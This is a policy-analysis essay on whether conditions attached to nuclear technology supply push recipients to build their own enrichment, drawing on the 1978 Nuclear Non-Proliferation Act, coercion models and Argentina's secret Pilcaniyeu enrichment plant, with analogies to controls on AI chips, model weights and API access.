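# Does conditional supply of technology push recipients to build their own? Evidence from nuclear nonproliferation and its limits for AI access controls

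## Conditions on nuclear supply and on AI access

Countries that sell nuclear reactors, fuel and know-how have attached conditions to those sales since the 1950s, because civil and military nuclear programmes share materials and machines. A buyer typically promises to use the goods only for peaceful purposes, lets inspectors check, and asks the seller's permission before doing certain things with the used fuel. The United States tightened its terms sharply in the 1970s. Critics have argued ever since that such conditions backfire, because a buyer that cannot count on foreign supply builds its own plants and the seller then has no leverage over it. Defenders answer that most buyers kept buying and followed the rules. Governments and companies that control advanced AI chips and models now hear both arguments as they decide whom to supply and on what terms.

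The U.S. Congress addressed this worry in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*, which required the president to report every year on whether any of the Act's own policies had been, on balance, "counterproductive from the standpoint of preventing proliferation".

### The question, and four things a supplier can do

The testable question is whether attaching or tightening a condition makes a recipient more likely to build its own capability, or to build it sooner, than unconditional supply or outright refusal would. A condition could speed up a recipient's own programme relative to unconditional supply and still slow it relative to refusal, so people who compare it with different alternatives can agree on every fact of a case and disagree about whether the policy failed.

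Dates can only partly show whether a condition led a recipient to build its own technology. A condition cannot have started a programme that already existed, though it may have sped it up, and a programme that began after a condition might have begun anyway. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, faced this problem when it reviewed the Act. Its report, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), lists encouraging and discouraging events since 1978 and concludes that it was difficult to say how far American policy had influenced either.

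The debate also tends to conflate four actions. Conditional supply is sale or access that continues only while the recipient keeps to stated terms. A retroactive condition is a new term that the supplier imposes on an agreement already in force. By then the recipient may have built reactors around the old terms, so it may well react differently from a buyer who sees the same condition before signing. A cut-off ends existing supply, either because the recipient refused or broke a condition or because the supplier changed its policy. Denial is refusal to supply on any terms the recipient could meet. A country facing denial has no conditions to comply with and loses no supply by building its own.

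The nuclear-policy analyst James Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, similarly distinguishes between suppliers' strategies. The United States followed "develop and deny" for all nuclear technology between 1946 and 1954. Since the 1950s it has followed "develop and disseminate" for its standard power reactors, selling them subject to conditions. For reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel), it has mostly chosen "desist and discourage" since 1976, refraining at home and urging other countries to do the same. Acton adds that the strategies overlap in practice. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, whose joint company Urenco makes enrichment centrifuges, have a general policy against selling the technology but made exceptions for the United States and France.

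The bigger problem in tracing causes is that one customer often faces several of these policies at once. In the late 1970s, for example, the United States attached conditions to the reactor fuel it exported and refused to export enrichment or reprocessing plants at all. If a country that bought the fuel then built its own enrichment plant, the conditions, the refusal, or both could explain why.

A shortage of enrichment capacity, unrelated to nonproliferation, also confounds the evidence. In 1974 the United States, then the world's main seller of enrichment, stopped taking new orders for almost four years until it could build more capacity. According to GAO, this left most of the world's users of enriched uranium without a known source of additional fuel, and foreign enrichers used the interval to establish themselves. A government that decided in 1975 to build its own enrichment plant may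 have been reacting to the suspension rather than to nonproliferation conditions.

### Reactor fuel and bomb material

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Heavy-water reactors, the type Canada developed, can run on natural uranium because heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) absorbs few neutrons. Light-water reactors, the most common type, use ordinary water, which absorbs more neutrons, so their fuel must be enriched to 3 or 4 per cent uranium-235, in the figures GAO used. The choice of reactor therefore decides whether the owner has to import enriched uranium or heavy water. Because heavy water lets a country run reactors without enrichment, Congress put its production on the same list of sensitive technologies as enrichment and reprocessing.

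Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The industry measures and sells this effort in separative work units (SWU). Weapons designers want about 90 per cent uranium-235. Reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent has already absorbed roughly two-thirds of the separative work needed to reach that level, because the plant removes most of the uranium-238 early in the process. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if its operators rearrange the machines or feed the product back in.

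The other route uses plutonium, which forms in any uranium-fuelled reactor and stays in the used fuel until someone separates it chemically, a process called reprocessing. Plutonium can also fuel reactors. In the 1970s West Germany, Japan and Britain, which had nuclear industries but little uranium, hoped to use it in breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they consume. A government could therefore sincerely want reprocessing for energy security. A weapon requires only a small amount of material. Acton gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) thresholds as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Some experts think that even a beginner could build a weapon with less.

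### From Atoms for Peace to full-scope safeguards

The United States at first refused to share nuclear technology with other countries. President Eisenhower reversed this policy in December 1953 with his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations, which offered other countries the technology in exchange for promises of peaceful use and proposed an international agency. Congress authorised the new policy in 1954. By the end of 1955 Washington had negotiated 22 "agreements for cooperation", the framework treaties under which American reactors and fuel could go abroad. Those covering power reactors ran for as long as 40 years, but they generally did not oblige the United States to ship anything. It was legally committed only once there was a specific supply contract and an export licence, and this limit on its obligations became important in 1978.

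The IAEA was founded in 1957 and from 1963 took over the inspections that American officials had at first carried out. These inspections and the bookkeeping behind them are called safeguards. Inspectors check that the uranium and plutonium in a plant match the declared inventory, adjusted for what has arrived or left. Safeguards are supposed to deter the diversion of material by making early discovery likely, but they cannot physically stop it.

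Early safeguards covered only the reactor or fuel supplied and the material produced with it. They did not cover a second reactor that the recipient built itself, even next door to the first. Item-specific safeguards like these still applied in India, Israel and Pakistan in 2016 (Acton 2016).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), concluded in 1968 and in force since 1970, went much further. Countries without nuclear weapons pledged never to make or acquire them and accepted "full-scope safeguards", which cover all their peaceful nuclear activities, including anything they built themselves. In return, the treaty's parties promised "the fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and knowledge under Article IV, and committed to work towards disarmament.

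Two features of the bargain explain many of the later disputes. The treaty required safeguards on exports to countries that had not joined it, but only on the exported item, so a country outside the treaty could keep importing without opening its other plants to inspectors. The standard safeguards agreement does not limit a member's nuclear activities, provided the member declares the material and admits inspectors. Most governments read this as a right to enrich and reprocess, but the US government reads the treaty more narrowly. A supplier that provides fuel only to countries that give up enrichment is therefore asking them to give up something most members believe the treaty allows.

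In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Neither the reactor nor the reprocessing plant was under IAEA safeguards. Until then, American policy had relied mainly on promises and inspections. Afterwards it focused increasingly on limiting who could enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel.

The first collective response was the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2017) describes how seven countries, including the Soviet Union, formed it in 1975 to restrain nuclear exports. The group published common guidelines in 1978 and did not meet again until 1991. The guidelines did not require full-scope safeguards, and the United States tried and failed to get the 1980 NPT review conference to endorse that requirement.

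By then the United States had acted alone. Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in 1978 by 411 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 3 in the Senate. Its central condition barred exports of reactors, nuclear fuel and sensitive technology to any country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards covered all of that country's peaceful nuclear activities at the time of the export. This was slightly weaker than the treaty's version because it required no promise about the future. Congress allowed a grace period of 18 months for new licence applications and 24 months for first shipments, and let the president waive the condition, subject to a congressional veto. The act also required American consent before a buyer could reprocess American fuel or pass it on. Exports would end altogether if a country exploded a nuclear device, broke a safeguards agreement or helped another country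 towards a bomb.

The Act also directed the president to negotiate international fuel guarantees as a reward for countries that accepted full-scope safeguards and set up no new enrichment or reprocessing plants of their own. GAO describes the purpose as dissuading other nations from "prematurely acquiring" such plants. The drafters therefore shared the critics' premise that unreliable supply pushes buyers towards self-sufficiency, but they expected dependable fuel to offset the effect of stricter terms. GAO found in 1981 that the assurances either had not materialised or were not much of an incentive, partly because the world by then had more enrichment capacity than it needed.

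The Act left existing agreements standing but in substance imposed new conditions on them retroactively. Congress told the president to seek their renegotiation, with no deadline and, as a rule, no penalty for a partner that declined. But each shipment still needed a licence, and the new licensing criteria applied whatever the underlying agreement said. A country with decades left on its agreement could therefore lose its fuel supply in 1980 for refusing inspections it had never accepted. Congress gave EURATOM, the nuclear body of the European Community, an exemption from the new consent rules, provided it agreed within a month to renegotiate. EURATOM refused, and American exports to it stopped. They resumed after it consented in July 1978 to "discuss" the matter.

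The other suppliers adopted the full-scope requirement in 1992 but were more lenient about old contracts, letting exporters claim that an earlier deal exempted a sale. Hibbs shows that Russia made this claim about reactors for India and China made it about reactors for Pakistan, but neither produced the contracts that would have settled whether the claim was true. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement by consensus.

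### Fuel, enrichment and weapons are separate outcomes

A country that "builds its own" may become self-sufficient in civil fuel, acquire enrichment or reprocessing, or make weapons. None of these implies the next. A country with heavy-water reactors and uranium mines can fuel itself without enriching anything. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have run centrifuge programmes under safeguards and have no bombs, although any country with such plants has some capacity for nuclear hedging, which means keeping a weapon within short reach without building one. Nor does making weapons require a civil fuel industry. Every country that had acknowledged a nuclear explosion by 1981, except India, had made its material in dedicated military facilities.

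The definition of "proliferation" adds to the confusion. The word used to mean the spread of weapons, but GAO also included the spread of the capability to make them, so a safeguarded plant in a country with no military plans could count as a failure. Under this broader definition, both critics and defenders of the Act could find support in GAO's findings. GAO noted that since 1978 no further country had acknowledged an explosion and the expected rush towards enrichment and reprocessing had "abated somewhat", but Pakistan appeared to be seeking a bomb.

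The middle outcome is rarer than one might expect from the argument about it. Acton counted 71 states, plus Taiwan, with significant nuclear activities in the mid-2010s, but only 15 operated enrichment or reprocessing plants. An indigenous capability can also rely on foreign technology. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea built their centrifuges on illicitly acquired technology that originated with Urenco.

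### What suppliers can attach conditions to in AI

AI has no single equivalent of reactor fuel. A supplier can provide four things, and it keeps a different degree of control over each.

Chips here are the specialised processors that developers use to train and run large AI models. Governments set many of the conditions on their supply through export licences that name the buyer and the permitted use and forbid resale to third parties. A delivered chip normally keeps working whatever the buyer does with it, so the supplier's leverage comes mostly from future shipments, repairs and software. In cloud computing, customers rent chips in someone else's data centre, and the provider can check who they are, restrict what they do, and end the rental at once.

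Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer, and usually modify it. Some developers publish weights under licences that prohibit certain uses or users, but they cannot recall a copy from someone who ignores the licence. Others keep the weights secret and sell only API access, which lets customers use the model while it stays on the provider's computers. These developers deny customers the weights but supply them with the model's output on conditions. The provider can monitor requests, limit them, or close a customer's account. API terms commonly exclude some countries, prohibit harmful uses such as cyberattacks, and forbid customers to train competing models on the output.

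## Why conditions might lead a buyer to build its own, or keep it from doing so

A buyer that accepts conditions usually pays less than it would to make its own supply, and in return the supplier keeps leverage over it. Some mechanisms push the buyer to escape that leverage, while others keep it dependent on the supplier, and most of them can operate in the same country at once.

### Reasons to build

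A domestic fuel plant insures a country against losing its foreign supply. A reactor owner with one foreign source of fuel can lose a year's electricity because of a diplomatic quarrel, and may plan for that quarrel long before it happens. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, reviews older controls on strategic technology and argues that the mere possibility of denial drove both allies and rivals to build alternatives. This is too hasty as a general rule, because countries that weighed the risk and kept buying are much harder to identify than countries that built something.

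Nuclear trade also runs on unequal terms. States with nuclear weapons do not have to open all their plants to inspectors, and a government without weapons may resent full-scope safeguards even if it has nothing to hide. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), a formal model of trade coercion, includes a related sentiment, a social norm against giving in. The stronger the norm, the deeper the shortage a government can withstand before it faces pressure at home. The model assumes this norm, so it shows what effect resentment would have but not how common it is.

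A restriction can also protect domestic producers from foreign competition, because customers who would have bought the better foreign product have to buy theirs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect among Chinese firms under export controls. Firms that lost access to controlled products raised their research spending by 49.1 per cent, and domestic suppliers of those products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted lines, though patents measure effort better than success. If a buyer can still import by following the rules, its domestic producers still face foreign competition, so conditional supply should protect them much less than denial does.

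A national enrichment programme brings officials and scientists funding and status, and a cut-off in foreign supply gives them their best argument for it. The political scientist Scott Sagan counted the "nuclear energy establishment" among the groups that might gain from a weapons programme whether or not the country did. Once a plant has a site and staff, the people who work there will defend it even if foreign supply resumes.

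Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that competition between suppliers lets buyers bargain for looser terms of use. A buyer that can get fuel from a rival supplier has less need of its own plant. But if the rival sells enrichment or reprocessing equipment, one supplier's strict terms may lead the buyer to get from the rival the technology that the strict supplier wanted to withhold.

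### Reasons to keep buying

Price is the main reason a buyer might not build its own enrichment plant. Large plants have lower unit costs, and a few companies own nearly all of them. World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts Russia's Rosatom at 27.1 million SWU a year in 2022 and Urenco at 17.9 million. The Brazilian and Japanese fuel companies together had 0.1 million, slightly less than one large reactor needs. A country with two or three reactors cannot get its unit costs close to those of the big enrichers.

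A supplier can also threaten to withhold more than fuel. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across several relationships. A government that could bear the loss of fuel imports may still accept the supplier's conditions if loans, arms and access to markets are at risk too.

Dependence makes a buyer easier to watch as well. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman distinguish two powers that come from controlling a hub in an economic network. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) summarises these as the "chokepoint effect" (denying access) and the "panopticon effect" (extracting information). Nuclear suppliers have both powers, because they can stop deliveries and because deliveries bring inspectors, foreign engineers and paperwork into the buyer's country. Nicholas Miller,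 in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), argues that civil programmes restrain proliferation partly because they expose weapons work earlier and make sanctions more damaging to the buyer.

Conditions that fail to stop a programme can still delay it, and the reasons for building may disappear in the meantime. A government that feared an enrichment shortage in 1975 but put off building its plant would have found, by the time GAO reported in 1981, that the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed.

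### A decision rule

A simple rule puts these pressures on one scale. The buyer builds if

pL + k > D + s

- p is the chance, in any one year, that the supplier cuts the buyer off, as the buyer judges it.
- L is the loss that a cut-off causes.
- k is the yearly burden of the conditions. It includes the cost of inspections, the value of activities the buyer has to give up, and whatever the government would pay to be rid of unequal treatment.
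- D is the yearly extra cost of home production over imports, with the cost of building the plant spread over its life.
- s is the expected yearly penalty for building, that is, the size of the sanctions multiplied by the chance that someone imposes them.

The left side is what the buyer escapes by building its own technology, and the right side is what it pays to do so. Resentment raises k, and a second fuel supplier lowers L. A protected market may lower D as domestic producers gain experience. For a government that wants the option of a bomb, D falls by the value of that option. If that value is large enough, the government will build its own technology even when p and k are zero.

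The rule should count only the part of k that a buyer avoids by building its own. A buyer that builds is still subject to full-scope safeguards but avoids item-specific ones, so the older, weaker item-specific system gave buyers a stronger reason to build.

A new condition generally changes both sides. It adds to k, and it adds to p because the buyer may now lose supply for breaking it. If the condition also forbids enrichment, it adds to s. The net effect depends on which increase is larger, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether conditions backfire.

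### One reactor, with illustrative figures

Suppose a country has a single 1-gigawatt reactor, which needs 120,000 SWU a year. Imported enrichment costs 150 dollars per SWU and home production costs 450, a difference of 300 dollars, so D is 36 million dollars a year. A lost year of power costs 320 million dollars. If k and s are zero, the buyer should build if p exceeds 36/320, which is about 11 per cent, or roughly one cut-off every nine years.

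These figures are illustrative, but the import figures are close to current conditions. A reactor of this size uses about 25 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, according to the reference site Nuclear Power, and *Uranium and Thorium Resources* gives 5.874 SWU per kilogram for fuel enriched to 4 per cent. That implies about 147,000 SWU a year, somewhat above the assumed 120,000, though a reactor that burns its fuel more thoroughly needs less. US reactor owners paid an average of 108.70 dollars per SWU in 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Uranium prices steady as EIA releases annual market report*. Zacks' investor note *Centrus Energy Positioned for U.S. Nuclear Fuel Shift* reports record spot prices that year, so a new customer might well pay 150. The 450 dollars for home production is a guess at what a small plant would cost. The 320 million dollars works out at about 40 dollars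 per megawatt-hour and assumes that the country can buy replacement electricity.

The answer is sensitive to these assumptions, and most of all to the cost of home production and the availability of replacement power.

| Assumption changed | D (million dollars a year) | L (million dollars) | Break-even p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36 | 320 | 11% |
| Imports cost 108.70 dollars per SWU | 41 | 320 | 13% |
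| The reactor needs 147,000 SWU | 44 | 320 | 14% |
| Home production costs 250 dollars per SWU | 12 | 320 | 4% |
| No replacement power, so the loss is five times larger | 36 | 1,600 | 2% |

Countries with many reactors have a better commercial case for enrichment than countries with one, whatever conditions they face, because a larger home plant would probably bring down the cost per SWU. Without that saving, adding reactors would not change the break-even point, because D and L grow together.

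For the same reactor, a single condition can lead the buyer to build or to keep importing, depending on how likely it thinks sanctions are. Let p start at 8 per cent, with k and s at zero. The buyer imports, because its expected loss of 25.6 million dollars is less than the 36 million extra that building would cost. The supplier then adds a condition that raises p to 12 per cent and k to 4 million, so the left side rises to 42.4 million. Suppose sanctions for building would cost the buyer 20 million a year. If it puts the chance of sanctions at one half, the right side is 46 million and it keeps importing. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the right side is 38 million and it builds.

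Realistic values of p are hard to find. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) examines 45 decisions to coerce or retaliate. Pairs of countries above 0.8 on its index of asymmetry account for 71 per cent of these episodes but only 31 per cent of all pairs among eighty economies. A small country that buys from a superpower should therefore not treat p as negligible. But the United States outranks all 79 other economies on the 2022 figures, so nearly any episode it starts will look lopsided, and neither it nor China concentrated on the targets over which its advantage was greatest. The rule also requires a yearly rate of cut-offs for an ordinary customer, which a list of episodes does not provide.

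### Stockpiles and other insurance

A buyer that fears a short interruption can store a year's fuel, which is much cheaper than building an enrichment plant. A reactor of this size needs about 200 tonnes of uranium oxide a year, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*. At the average price US buyers paid in 2025, that would cost about 26 million dollars. Enrichment adds 18 million, and an allowance of 16 million for the remaining steps of making the fuel brings the total to 60 million. Financing the stock at 5 per cent costs 3 million a year, a twelfth of the extra cost of home enrichment. If the stock prevents the whole loss, it is worth its cost once the yearly chance of a short cut-off exceeds about 1 per cent.

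A stock of fuel eventually runs out, however, and an enrichment plant takes years to build. Even though Urenco has run centrifuges for decades and already has a licensed site in the United States, the trade magazine POWER reports that construction of its new plant there is due to start in 2029 and production in 2032, with further machines arriving until 2036. A newcomer that started building only after its supply was cut off would need several years of fuel in store.

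This interval also gives the supplier a way to punish building. If it stops deliveries on the day the buyer breaks ground, the buyer loses three years of power, which costs it 960 million dollars. Spread over a plant life of twenty years, that is 48 million a year, more than D itself. A three-year stock of fuel would remove this penalty for about 9 million a year while it lasts. A stockpile therefore reduces the need for a home plant but also removes one of the strongest deterrents to building one. A supplier worried about enrichment has reason to welcome a one-year stock but to be wary of a five-year stock.

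The type of stock also matters, because fuel gets used up while machines can keep producing. Law professors Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that American controls alternated between strict and lax, which let China lawfully stockpile equipment in the lax periods. Warning a buyer that it may lose access and then letting it stock up can make it less dependent.

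Buyers can also protect themselves with long contracts and a second supplier. World Nuclear News' *Urenco reports order book at record levels* puts Urenco's orders at 21.3 billion euros, with some contracts running into the 2040s. A contract protects the buyer against a seller that wants to withdraw, but not against the seller's government. The 1978 Act, for example, applied new US licensing criteria to existing agreements. Utilities that turned away from Russian enrichment after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 could buy from other established enrichers. UxC's *Enrichment Market Outlook* forecasts that this shift will shape the market more than any other event. International fuel banks hold shared reserves for countries whose supplier fails them.

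This kind of insurance also improves the buyer's bargaining position. In the model from *Tradeable Import Certificates*, a coerced country makes a concession worth half the difference between the political pressure on its own government during the crisis and the pressure on the coercer's. If the pressure is 10 on the buyer's government and 4 on the coercer's, the concession is worth 3. A stockpile that cuts the pressure on the buyer's government to 5 reduces the concession to 0.5.

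### When the supplier chooses its demands

The decision rule treats the burden of conditions as fixed. Recent models of economic coercion let the supplier choose it, knowing the buyer's alternatives. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), governments first decide whether to subsidise home producers or restrict imports. A dominant supplier then threatens to withhold an input from foreign firms unless they meet its demands, and production follows. A firm accepts as long as V − T is at least V₀, where V is what it earns with the input, T is the cost of the demands, and V₀ is what it earns without the input.

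The supplier therefore sets T equal to V − V₀ and takes the entire gain from trade, leaving the buyer with V₀, which is what it would have had alone. The buyer's government foresees that cheap imports will leave it no better off, so it has good reason to raise V₀ in advance. In the simplest version of the model, which Clayton and colleagues apply to financial services, each country shuts out the supplier's product completely and subsidises its own. They call this result stark, and their general model predicts only a tendency in that direction. They also assume that a country cannot build a substitute after a cut-off within the period they study, so it has to prepare beforehand.

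The supplier loses too, because nobody buys from it. It can do better by committing to take only a fraction μ of V. Buyers then keep (1 − μ)V, which for a small enough μ is more than they could earn alone, so they leave at least part of their market open. Conditions that a nuclear supplier announces before the sale and does not change afterward work somewhat like this commitment. A retroactive condition breaks it, and other customers who see this may raise their own estimates of p and k. The comparison is limited because the supplier in the model wants to take as much as the buyer will bear, whereas a government that attaches safeguards to fuel mostly wants the buyer not to make a bomb.

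The decision rule implies a similar ceiling on demands, since a buyer will tolerate conditions only up to k = D + s − pL. For the illustrative reactor, with p at 5 per cent and s at zero, the ceiling is 20 million dollars a year. If government research cuts the cost of home production from 450 to 350 dollars per SWU, D falls to 24 million and the ceiling to 8 million. A half-finished programme can therefore get a country better terms without producing any fuel, so having one does not prove that the country intends to stop importing.

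Even a small alternative source may be enough to weaken a supplier's power over a buyer. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) argues that a supplier with 95 per cent of an input has far more power than one with 85 per cent, because the last few points decide whether the target has any workable substitute. It cites Russia, which developed its own payment system after Western sanctions in 2014 and suffered less than many expected from the financial sanctions of 2022. In uranium enrichment, the largest producer, Rosatom, had about 44 per cent of world capacity in 2022, so most buyers could in principle go elsewhere. Buyers had much less choice in the early 1970s, when the United States dominated the market.

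*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines competition between suppliers. When two powers offer close substitutes, each tries to weaken the other's product, and their demands on buyer countries partly cancel out. Those countries gain a better alternative without building anything. When the products are not substitutes, the two powers tend to accommodate each other, and the buyers lose that advantage.

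Two other models help explain who decides to build and when. In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) show that when a firm gives up an alternative supplier, that supplier becomes less useful to other firms. The firm ignores this harm, but a government takes it into account. A utility will normally buy the cheapest fuel, which leaves the state to decide whether to pay for independence. In *Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War*, Benson, Smith and Dong (2024) let dependence grow over time and find that it gives the other side leverage in political disputes. A country planning ten reactors may therefore act well before it has much to lose, because it would lose far more once all ten were running.

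Governments already pursue what this literature calls anti-coercion policy. The European Union has an Economic Security Strategy and an Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that permits countermeasures. However, Wolf (2026), in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, finds that the law lacks clear guidelines for using them. In the rule, a credible countermeasure lowers p and a wider choice of suppliers lowers L, so both make home production less attractive.

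### Four checks for each case

*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) summarises the political scientist David Baldwin as arguing that economic pressure should be judged against what would have happened without it, since full compliance is rare. For conditional supply, the comparison is with what the buyer would have built anyway. Four questions help to estimate that.

1. Did the programme start before the restriction? Research, the decision to build and construction have separate dates, and a restriction can influence only the steps that follow it. The Chinese government launched its most ambitious chip drive in 2014 and 2015, before the allied controls that CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* discusses, so those controls cannot have caused the launch.

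2. Did the buyer already prefer autonomy? A government that turned down cheap and secure supply, or wanted a weapons option, would probably have built under any terms. Statements made after a cut-off are weak evidence, because blaming the supplier is convenient.

3. Did the restriction change the programme's size, speed or purpose? Budgets, staffing and deadlines from before and after it are the best evidence. CSIS, a Washington think tank, finds that the allied controls gave China's existing drive a new motive, the prospect of losing access to high-end chips.

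4. What did independence cost, and how long did it take? A plant that opens fifteen years late and makes fuel at three times the import price may count as a success for the supplier that wanted delay, even though the buyer got its plant. The answer also depends on how much the buyer still imports.

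## Argentina and Brazil: enrichment after the American terms changed

Critics of conditional supply cite Argentina more often than any other country, because an Argentine official made the same argument they do. On 18 November 1983 Carlos Castro Madero, the retired naval officer who ran the atomic energy commission (CNEA), announced that Argentina could enrich uranium. It had done so in secret at a plant near Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia. He presented the plant as a response to the United States ending its supply of enriched uranium in 1978. He said that a policy of refusal would always fail against a country willing to develop technology with its own resources.

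### From the cut-off to Pilcaniyeu

Argentina used American enriched uranium in five small research reactors, some of which made isotopes for medicine and industry. It had signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1969. It had not joined the NPT, and it accepted safeguards only on imported goods and materials. The full-scope safeguards in the 1978 Act were therefore a retroactive condition for Argentina, and it refused them.

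The dispute became most serious over a research reactor for Peru. CNEA agreed to build the 10-megawatt reactor in November 1977, according to *Periferia y fronteras tecnológicas* (Hurtado de Mendoza, 2009), a history of the commission under the military government of 1976 to 1983. The design needed uranium enriched to 90 per cent. When the American terms changed, CNEA redesigned the reactor for 20 per cent, but the United States still refused to supply the uranium. The Act did not clearly require a refusal yet, because its grace period for new licence applications had not expired.

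Congress had passed the Act by March 1978. Within a few months a small group of physicists was reading up on enrichment in a library in Bariloche, and on 1 August Castro Madero secretly authorised the project. The group chose gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push a uranium gas through porous membranes that the lighter uranium-235 molecules cross slightly more easily. Each stage enriches the gas very little, so a plant needs hundreds or thousands of stages. The physicists thought Argentine industry could build 4,000 compressors but could not design a centrifuge.

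In February 1981, a 20-stage Argentine test unit produced a few milligrams of enriched uranium, which a chemist measured at night in a borrowed laboratory to keep the work secret. By 1983 the team had a 400-stage cascade at Pilcaniyeu. It ran for an average of ten minutes in early tests, and the engineers bought every car belt on sale in Bariloche during the trials. That October the cascade produced several kilograms of enriched gas.

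President Reynaldo Bignone informed his Brazilian counterpart on the day of the announcement, claiming in *Letter, Argentinian President Bignone to Brazilian President Figueiredo* (1983) that Argentina had succeeded without any external assistance. This was only partly true. Conrado Varotto, the physicist who led the project, noted in 1982 that all the equipment for making the membranes was American and some had arrived during the Falklands war. None of the project's imports was on an embargo list, and American companies were selling Argentina machinery for a fuel plant even though the United States had cut off the fuel.

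### Did the cut-off cause the plant?

American intelligence analysts did not fully accept Castro Madero's explanation. CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) reported it, but added that Argentina had for many years wanted a complete fuel cycle outside IAEA safeguards, and that the plant fitted this aim. They also suspected that he had timed the announcement to protect the nuclear budget, because an elected government was about to take office. Two years later, CIA's *Argentina* (1985) judged that the nuclear programme owed more to a need for prestige than to energy independence or weapons. It found no evidence that Argentina intended to build a bomb.

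Hurtado de Mendoza rejects the prestige explanation. He describes an organisation that had pursued technological independence since the 1960s, mainly to develop Argentine industry, and kept that aim through several changes of government. The five years of secrecy also count against prestige as the main motive, although Castro Madero clearly meant the announcement to impress.

Both explanations imply that Argentina already preferred autonomy, and its decisions before the 1978 cut-off, which the cut-off cannot have caused, support this. CNEA separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1967. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it chose natural-uranium reactors largely because Argentina could develop the whole fuel cycle for them at home. It hired a contractor for a reprocessing plant in 1977, while it could still buy American uranium.

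In 1976 Castro Madero said that Argentina had not yet settled its policy on enrichment. He saw more profit in exporting enriched uranium than raw uranium, and suggested studying a shared enrichment plant for Latin America. CNEA seems to have done no serious work on enrichment until 1978, and then it acted within months. Varotto also dated the decision to the passage of the Act. He and Castro Madero had an interest in blaming Washington, but the dates of the internal documents support their account.

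The cut-off is a weaker explanation for the size of the plant. CNEA planned to make 500 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which contains 100 kilograms of uranium-235. A 10-megawatt research reactor running continuously consumes less than 5 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. Argentina's largest research reactor and Peru's were both about this size, so the planned output was several times what Argentina needed to replace the American supply, even allowing for the uranium-235 left in used fuel. CNEA also wanted to slightly enrich the fuel for its power reactors, which would make them more efficient, and to sell enriched uranium abroad.

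The loss of American fuel does not explain why the work continued either. By April 1982 the Soviet Union had agreed to enrich Argentine uranium, China had supplied some more, and Castro Madero was saying that his programme hardly depended on the United States. The Reagan administration then relaxed American policy and, according to an August 1983 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, approved the sale to Argentina of 143 tonnes of American-made heavy water owned by West Germany. Argentina went ahead with the plant anyway. Having lost one supplier, it may reasonably have distrusted the next, but if it had only wanted fuel for research reactors, it would have had good reason to stop.

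The cut-off therefore probably turned a vague interest in enrichment into a project, though the organisation might well have started one later anyway. This supports the critics with a real example of a restriction speeding up a sensitive programme. But the restriction was a retroactive condition followed by a cut-off, and the government already wanted a full fuel cycle. The case is much weaker evidence of how a buyer without that ambition would respond to terms it knew before signing.

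### German and Swiss suppliers instead of Canada

Canada changed its terms before the United States did. In 1973 it had sold Argentina a heavy-water power reactor for Embalse, in Córdoba province. It reconsidered its terms after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, and from 1976 it limited nuclear exports to countries that ratified the NPT or otherwise accepted full-scope safeguards (Bratt 1998, *CANDU or CANDon't*). Canada applied this rule to its existing agreements with Argentina, including one on technology transfer that was less than a year old. In 1977 it said it would not supply heavy water for Embalse.

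Two years later CNEA invited bids for a third power reactor, Atucha II, and for a plant to make heavy water. Atomic Energy of Canada offered to build both. CNEA instead awarded the reactor contract to West Germany's KWU for $1.3 billion and the contract for the heavy-water plant, at Arroyito, to the Swiss firm Sulzer for $300 million. Castro Madero said that choosing the Canadians would have tied Argentina to a single supplier and exposed its programme to outside interference.

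The West German and Swiss governments required safeguards only on what their companies supplied. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of the Argentine Republic* (1981), for example, applies to the Arroyito plant. The Carter administration had pressed West Germany and Canada not to sell a heavy-water plant unless Argentina opened all its facilities. In 1980, two years after Argentina's secret enrichment project began, West Germany defended the Atucha II contract on the grounds that every operating Argentine facility was under safeguards.

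This is the supplier competition that Gheorghe describes. Canada's stricter terms did not get inspectors into Pilcaniyeu, and they probably contributed to Canada losing the sale. But Canada's bid also suffered because Atomic Energy of Canada had lost heavily on Embalse, wanted protection against Argentine inflation, and was caught up in a scandal over payments to a sales agent. CNEA might have preferred two suppliers to one even if all the bidders had offered the same terms.

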